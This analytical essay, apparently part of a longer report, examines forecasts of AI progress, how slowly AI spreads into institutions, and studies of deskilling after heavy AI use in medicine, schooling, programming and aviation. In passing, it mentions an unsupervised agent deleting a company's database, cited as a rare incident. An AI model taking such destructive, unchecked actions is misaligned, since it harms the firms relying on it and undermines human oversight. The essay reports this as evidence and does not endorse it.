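The forecast that appears furthest off concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one of them. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions.

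If the proof holds, the forecast date of 2054 will have been 28 years too late, but nobody had formally validated the proof by late October 2026. A serious gap in it would leave the forecast open. Todd thinks the claim is probably right but says that validation could take several years. The Clay institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven.

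LEAP's forecasters thought an early solution was possible. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed. An event with a 10% chance is not very surprising when it happens. Some forecasters also gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 only because of the waiting period, so the figures may understate how capable they expected AI to be at mathematics.

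LEAP's question is easier to satisfy than the researchers' question because it counts AI help with a solution as well as a complete solution by AI. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter because the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The same proof could therefore count for LEAP years before it counted for Metaculus.

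The forecasters' reasons also show how hard it is to know whom to believe. Optimists in LEAP cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Many pessimists ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Discounting such talk would have been wise with Altman's and Musk's forecasts for 2025, but it may have been a mistake here.

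### How AI 2027 graded itself

Unlike most dramatic AI scenarios, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many figures that anyone can check. In February 2026, two of its writers compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario's predictions and estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 based on newer data, and Todd cites a later AI Futures Project estimate of 70% to 90%.

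The scenario places superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 49 months, moving the date to mid-2029. At 90%, it would take 36 months, moving the date to spring 2028.

The separate grades varied a great deal:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
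- On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- AI sped up AI research by less than the scenario had assumed.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, so their choices of method deserve attention. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the expected pace when compared with a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Averaging the grades by category gives roughly 60% to 65%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. They used the lower figure as their headline and disclosed the others, so there is no obvious sign that they graded themselves generously.

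A more important limitation is that 2025 was the easy part of the scenario to predict. Its later events depend on AI taking over AI research and greatly speeding it up, and revenue is weak evidence of whether that will happen. The closest measure is how much AI already helps researchers, and this was behind schedule. The scenario also described the course of events its writers thought most likely, not a median forecast, so somewhat slower progress need not contradict their views.

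Naam objects to using METR's tasks for such comparisons. He finds that on OpenAI's own research work, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The scenario's forecasts could therefore be accurate for benchmarks but not for the work those benchmarks are meant to represent. Naam's comparison covers only four months at one company, but it is closer to what matters for premise 2.

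### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

These results fit a pattern. Forecasters have lately underestimated benchmark progress and revenue, and have often overestimated how quickly AI would affect jobs and whole professions. The evidence that they underestimated benchmarks and revenue is good, though there are exceptions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly high. Most of these questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the large errors on revenue seem to be newer.

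Some forecasters have predicted AI benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than most researchers do.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
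| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group came closer on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts did, even though its members could answer months earlier. But they too underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, though, tripling in a year would have brought revenue to only $19 billion, and it grew almost fivefold.

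Older forecasts by researchers don't show the same bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. At the time of the review, AI could write school essays but couldn't fold laundry. Forecasts can be right on average even when some are far too early and others far too late.

The second half of the pattern, about jobs, has weaker support. It rests mostly on bold statements by Simon, Hinton, Altman and a few other prominent people, while the benchmark forecasts come from panels whose members knew their forecasts would be scored. The two kinds of forecast may have erred in opposite directions because different people made them, rather than because jobs are harder to predict than test scores. Panels are usually restrained when they forecast employment. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs in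 the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The outcome of that forecast isn't known yet, but Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and they were right.

LEAP's question about work hours allows a fairer test because the same panel answered it. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. The forecasters again underestimated the level of use, but they overestimated how fast it would grow. LEAP had told them that the share in 2024 was 2%, so they expected it to double. Researchers later revised the 2024 figure to about 4.1%, which means the share grew by about 40%.

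### From next year to the next few decades

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has so far given little indication of whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than the least accurate. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

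People may agree about the tests and still disagree about what follows from them. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a fast view, on which human-level AI is ten years away, and a slow view, on which it is forty. A model then scores above 90% on a hard mathematics test. If this result had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 10% chance under the slow view, the reader should raise the fast view's probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. But someone who holds the slow view because they think test scores are a poor guide to ordinary work might have given the result a 50% chance. In that case, the reader should raise the fast view's probability only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%.

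Recent surprises are strong evidence against people who expected AI to stall on mathematics and programming, but weak evidence against those who expect it to struggle elsewhere. Correcting every long-range forecast by the error on a benchmark would be a mistake. LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath scores to take more than five years to reach 75%, and a model passed that level in little over a year. Shortening their AGI timeline in the same proportion would move the date from 2050 to the early 2030s. A similar correction based on Simon's record would move it decades later, and we can't tell from either record which correction is right.

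Long-range forecasts can also be wrong when their reasoning is good. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Her median estimate for AGI's arrival was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* argues that her main premises have held up, including steady growth in computing power, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. That judgment relies on newer forecasts, because AGI has not arrived by any widely accepted test. Cotra herself moved her date to 2040 in 2022, which shows that such estimates are unstable even when an expert makes them.

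The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91 and leave the dispute about later decades almost unchanged.

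## How fast AI capability turns into everyday use

Knowing the exact year of AGI's arrival would not be enough to predict when hospitals, banks and tax offices would let machines do their work. Hinton misjudged this timing in his forecast about radiologists. Premise 3 is that institutions will hand work over to machines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued in widely discussed work that this will happen slowly.

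### Four stages with different speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, gradually and with people in control. It doesn't use the word to mean mundane. Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine Persuasion that AI's effects might be on the scale of the industrial revolutions.

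The 2025 essay divides the path from laboratory to economy into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) gives these stages plainer names and uses programming as the example.

| Stage | In programming | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | language models improve | computing power, cost, researchers' attachment to popular ideas |
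| Products | companies build coding agents | lessons that come only from real use |
| Early adoption | programmers learn to supervise the agents | time to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | firms might write separate software for each person or team | reorganising firms, retraining staff, changing laws |

Methods can improve quickly when a computer can test them. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, points out that the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars, by contrast, have been in development for about 20 years because each improvement has to go through careful trials on real roads.

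Products can also fail in ways that laboratory tests don't reveal. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on doctors already suspecting the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why institutions are cautious. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

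Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan said in July 2026 that it takes decades and had not really started even in programming. Institutions can also get stuck with old technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan says his framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern, though he doubts that this would remove the later obstacles. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials on thousands of people, and an AI system can't avoid those trials by improving its own code.

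Narayanan expects institutions to hand over a great deal to AI eventually. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, he calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility worth taking seriously. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, while people keep the work that nobody has yet defined. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's view seems to allow AGI-like systems to take over much of human work within a few decades. Their view therefore counts against a sudden handover in the next few years, but their timetable is compatible with the claim that humans could become dependent on machines within decades.

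### Forty years of electric power

The electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied, is the standard example of a long lag. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but the benefits of electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics until about 1920, nearly 40 years later.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. The first owners to try electricity replaced only the engine, and they gained little. The large gains came after owners realised they could deliver electric power anywhere in the factory, which let them arrange the whole factory as a production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently, and industries could only learn how by experiment. Narayanan expects the same disappointment for companies that buy AI agents as "drop-in replacements"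 for workers.

David's case shows that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but we can't infer from it how long AI will take. The case also concerns productivity, and dependence can come much sooner. An owner who scrapped the steam engine and ran the old belts from an electric motor might produce no more than before, yet the factory would stop in a power cut. In the working definition's terms, output with the machine (Y1) would hardly rise, while output after losing it (Y2) would fall to almost nothing. An office could make the same mistake by replacing its clerks with AI agents that do the job no better.

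### Software that needs no wiring

The main reply to the electricity comparison is that offices already have the computers. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. AI agents can also use the same programs and documents as the staff, so they might fit into an office that nobody has redesigned, and even help with their own installation. Competition would then spread their use, since an insurer that used them to settle claims at half the cost would force its rivals to follow or lose customers.

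Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". People who have access to a product may not use it, or may use it only for small jobs. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

But the later history of reasoning models suggests that adoption can also happen quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically, although users' habits had not changed in the previous year. Electricity companies could not rearrange their customers' factories in this way. Habit therefore slows the adoption of AI less where a supplier controls the default settings, but changing a default doesn't change an institution's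 rules, such as a hospital's rules about who signs a prescription.

Agents that install themselves would still have to learn the work. Much of the knowledge an organisation relies on is in its employees' heads, and organisations are often unwilling or legally unable to share their data, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. A very capable agent might learn a good deal by working alongside people for a few months, as new employees do. That would shorten the lag considerably, and it is probably the best reason to doubt that electricity is a good guide to how fast AI will spread.

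In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point about competition. If a person has to approve everything an AI system does, they expect that person to start approving without checking, or the firm to lose out to a less careful rival. They put more trust in audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the law. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is public and regulators can act on it at once, whereas someone who wrongly loses a benefit payment may never find out that a machine made the decision.

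Fear of falling behind can also lead firms to act before the technology is ready. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly see this as evidence of hype. It should still worry anyone concerned about dependence, because a firm that lets its experts go loses their skills whether or not the AI works.

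Some of those executives may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In another survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. Official filings show much less replacement. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff forms for employers to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 layoffs. But companies fill in the form themselves, and it doesn't cover jobs they leave vacant.

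### Breadth, depth and delegation

People who cite figures for AI use often mix up how many people use it (breadth), what share of their work they use it for (depth), and how much of its output they accept without checking (delegation).

An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If workers were as likely to use it as other adults, the average user spent 1.25% to 8.75% of their working time on it, or between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of work hours, which is equivalent to doing an hour and a quarter's work in each hour spent using AI.

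The same survey made headlines because AI appeared to be spreading faster than personal computers, which 20% of adults had adopted within three years of reaching the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They add that comparing hours of use instead of numbers of users might show that personal computers spread faster.

AI use has deepened since then. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with about 4.1% of American work hours in 2024 and 5.7% by the end of 2025, so the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours grew about 1.41-fold. If that ratio kept growing by the same factor each year, the share of assisted hours would follow the same kind of S-shaped curve as benchmark scores, reaching about 25% by the end of 2030 and half by early 2034. This projection is weak because it rests on two survey estimates, and LEAP's experts expected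 only 18% by 2030. Still, even if AI use grew no faster than it did in 2025, heavy use would take less than forty years to arrive.

Delegation, meaning the use of AI output without checking it, is the hardest part of everyday use to observe. Suppose 80% of an office's staff use AI, have it do a tenth of their work, and check 95% of what it produces. Unchecked AI output then makes up 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.4%, of the office's work. If the staff stop checking, that share rises twentyfold to 8%, but surveys of how many people use AI and for how long would show no change.

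Widespread use of AI in medicine can be mistaken for dependence on it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and these doctors had presumably already formed their own opinion.

Programming provides some direct evidence of whether people check AI's work. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the programmers' saved changes. In "vibe coding", where people accept an agent's work without reviewing it, the changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. The programmers volunteered to record their sessions, so they may be more careful than most.

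| Statistic | Mainly measures | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 | breadth | how much and for what |
| AI assisted with 5.7% of American work hours by the end of 2025 | depth | whether anyone checked the results |
| Most American doctors use AI | breadth | whether it affects diagnosis or treatment |
| AI wrote 65% of new code at Snap, according to its chief executive | depth, in one task | who decided what to build and who tested it |
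| 44% of agents' code survived in SWE-chat | delegation, indirectly | how carefully people reviewed what they kept |

Breadth matters least for dependence. Depth gives a rough idea of how much output an office would lose without AI, and delegation affects whether its staff stay in practice and notice mistakes. But a low figure for depth can be misleading. Payroll, for example, takes up a tiny share of a company's work hours, but if only the AI system can run it, nobody gets paid when the system fails.

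Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work is one of the most critical gaps in the evidence. They still think such use is rare, and argue that when an agent deletes a company's database, the story spreads because it is so unusual. They may be right, but news stories are a poor guide to how common such use is. Reporters have little reason to cover an unsupervised agent that works well for months, though that is when a firm would be most likely to stop checking it.

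### More code and slightly more software

Programming is the best place to look for early signs of handover, because AI is good at it and few regulations restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a programmer's work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two mostly unchanged.

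Their main evidence is a study called "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code", which covers 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This appears to be the research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* MIT Sloan reports a rise in coding activity of up to 180%, much less than eightfold, presumably because it uses a different measure. It also reports 30% more releases and says that downloads did not rise to match.

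A small calculation shows that the two results fit together. If writing code takes a fraction f of the work on a release and AI makes it eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/8)

This equals 1.3 when f is about 0.26. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that estimates of the time programmers spend coding range from 9% to 61% across studies, so 26% is quite plausible. With that share, releases could grow by only about 36% even if AI wrote code instantly. Agents may write longer programs, so eight times as many lines doesn't necessarily mean that the code was written eight times as fast, but the limit doesn't depend on the exact speed.

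*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the same division of labour in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better models won't remove the outer layers, because somebody must choose what a firm wants and take responsibility for it. This argument is more convincing for choosing than for testing. One of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable, and that could change. Narayanan's team measured reliability by whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five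 or ten percentage points. If reliability starts to catch up, managers will have less reason to pay for checking, and people may stay in the delivery layer only because the law requires it.

Jobs data show a partial handover of work to AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than otherwise. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so the real effect may be milder. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, and that a firm can get the effect of layoffs within a few years by not replacing people who leave. This is how the imaginary insurance office lost its ability to settle claims.

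Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer of the future to resemble a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The operator still decides where the load goes, which is reassuring if the fear is that people will surrender decisions to machines. But the building site depends completely on the crane, since no number of labourers could lift a steel beam to the thirtieth floor by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about human control, and the world could still become dependent on AI.

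### Adding a lag to the date of AGI

The simplest way to include diffusion in a forecast is to add a fixed number of years to the date of AGI. The table does this for an early and a late AGI date, with the number of years from 2026 in brackets.

| AGI arrives | After 10 years of diffusion | After 30 years of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2045 (19 years) | 2065 (39 years) |
| 2050 | 2060 (34 years) | 2080 (54 years) |

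Humans could become dependent on machines within 30 years only if AGI arrives early and spreads quickly, but 40 years is enough unless AGI arrives late and spreads slowly. The estimate depends more on the lag between AGI and everyday use, which changes it by 20 years, than on the choice between the two AGI dates, which changes it by 15. Yet researchers have put far more effort into forecasting AGI than into estimating the lag.

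LEAP's experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If widespread use follows ten years after arrival, that implies roughly a 40% chance of widespread use by 2060. With a thirty-year lag, the date moves to 2080.

Counting a fixed lag from AGI probably puts everyday use too late, because it assumes that institutions wait for AGI before they start to adapt. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one as arguing that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. If so, there is no reason to start counting at AGI. David counted from Edison's first power station, when electric motors were still crude. The equivalent starting point for AI might be the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A forty-year lag would then end in 2062, whether AGI arrives in 2035, in 2050 or never. Programmers would use AI routinely long before air traffic controllers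 did, and a firm that dismissed its experts early could become dependent on AI well before it had learned to use it properly.

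## Whether heavy use of AI makes people unable to do without it

Premise 4 is that people will be unable to take work back from machines without unbearable losses. The best evidence on this comes from people who used a machine and then worked without it. There are few such studies, most are small, and their results conflict. They mainly show whether people's ability after losing the machine (Y2 in the working definition) is lower than it was before they had it (Y0).

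### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most discussed result comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. The same 19 doctors then worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

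The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, while the rate with AI was 25.3%. The software therefore seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but doctors using it did no better than they had alone in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if their unaided doctors had also got used to having it.

Suppose a clinic needs a detection rate of 25%. On these figures, its doctors could reach that rate before they started using AI, and they can just reach it with AI. When the software is off they fall 2.6 points short, and that whole shortfall would be ability they had lost.

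But these doctors are unlikely to have forgotten their skill in three months, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If the problem is attention, it should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

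Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may hurry, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

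Most of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have dropped only to about 26.4%. The centres with the best rates at the start also declined the most, as one would expect if their early success was partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

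A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's percentages can be compared within a row but not between the two studies.

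| Doctors | Before AI (Y0) | With AI (Y1) | Without AI, after exposure (Y2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Pedersen and colleagues | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Pedersen and colleagues | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain mainly because those with the highest rates did most of the examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis allows for that, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappears. The doctors also had well over a year of learning on the job between those phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

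The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The bottom of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points also includes losses far too small for the Norwegian trial to detect.

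Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, think the effect may fade once the software is gone, which would mean a short recovery time.

The rest of the medical evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The evidence suggests that alternating between AI and unaided work may make experienced specialists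 less watchful, but nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of skill among them.

### Pupils, programmers and pilots

Experienced doctors had their skills before they began using AI, but beginners who use it may never acquire them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI.

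The pupils were learning the material for the first time, so they have no score from before they used AI (Y0). The best substitute is the group that worked without AI. Compared with that group, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored higher in practice (Y1) but lower on the later exam, which they took without AI (Y2). Pupils who used the hint-giving version scored even higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The loss therefore came from how pupils used AI, and a change in the software largely prevented it. The main weakness is that the exam followed soon after a few practice sessions at one school, so it can't show whether the gap would last or grow over years of schooling.

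Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar gap among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people, mostly in junior jobs, to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50% and the other half 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, so there was little gain in speed to offset the lower scores. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than people who had it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, and programmers who forget a library can usually look it up.

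The research on pilots covers much longer exposure to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so some of them may always have been weak at these tasks.

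In both the cockpit and the programming study, the weakest results were on finding faults and working out what to do next. People need those abilities to notice that a machine has gone wrong and to take over from it. If those abilities are also the first to fade, people may manage without the machine in a routine drill but fail in an emergency. Two small studies can't establish that, but the risk is plausible enough that tests of retained skill should include unexpected faults.

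### Reluctance and inability

Programmers provide the clearest sign that people dislike working without AI. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Fortune reported that they had expected it to make them faster. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

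METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new participants took 4% less, but both estimates are consistent with AI having no effect.

In a note the following February, METR (2026) called these estimates unreliable because many programmers were avoiding the half of the work they would have to do without AI. More programmers than before declined to take part. Of those surveyed, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that forbade AI. Another said that doing much work "the old fashioned way" felt like walking across a city after getting used to an Uber.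 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of this reluctance.

One programmer admitted avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. By that account, the programmer is reluctant to do these jobs without AI but still able to, though ten times more slowly. Output is far higher with AI than without it, but METR's trial doesn't show that unaided output has fallen below what it was before people used AI. To find that out, METR would have to compare how well the same people work unaided in different years.

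Reluctance to work without AI could still lead to dependence later, if customers come to expect every job to be done in two hours or if people who avoid unaided work get out of practice.

Outages are a more natural test, because users don't choose them. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly in the shares of companies with fresh news. Some investors had apparently been using the chatbot to digest the news, and when it stopped they traded less instead of working through the news themselves. This is reliance as defined here, because nothing suggests that these investors couldn't read a company announcement, and a trade can usually wait a few hours.

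Short outages are weak evidence about whether people can do without AI, because people who expect a service back by the afternoon can wait. During longer outages, people look for workarounds. After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a rise in the use of tools for evading internet blocks. The ban therefore didn't fully cut off access to the chatbot, which is another reason to be careful with the finding that Italian programmers managed well without it. A clean test would need a long interruption that nobody could evade, in a workplace that had reorganised around AI, and no such case has been studied well.

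### From one skill to a whole society

Even perfect studies of this kind would miss the two most likely routes to large-scale dependence. One is the retirement of everyone who learned the work before AI, which would not happen within a trial of three months, or even three years. The other is a rise in needs, as in the example of the imaginary hospital's screening programme, and no test of skill would reveal it.

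A society can also adapt in ways that an individual can't, by keeping a few specialists, moving people between jobs or dropping the least important work. If most doctors in a city became a little worse at reading scans, hospitals could send the difficult ones to the few who had kept in practice. The amount of skill that individuals lose therefore doesn't by itself show whether a society is dependent.

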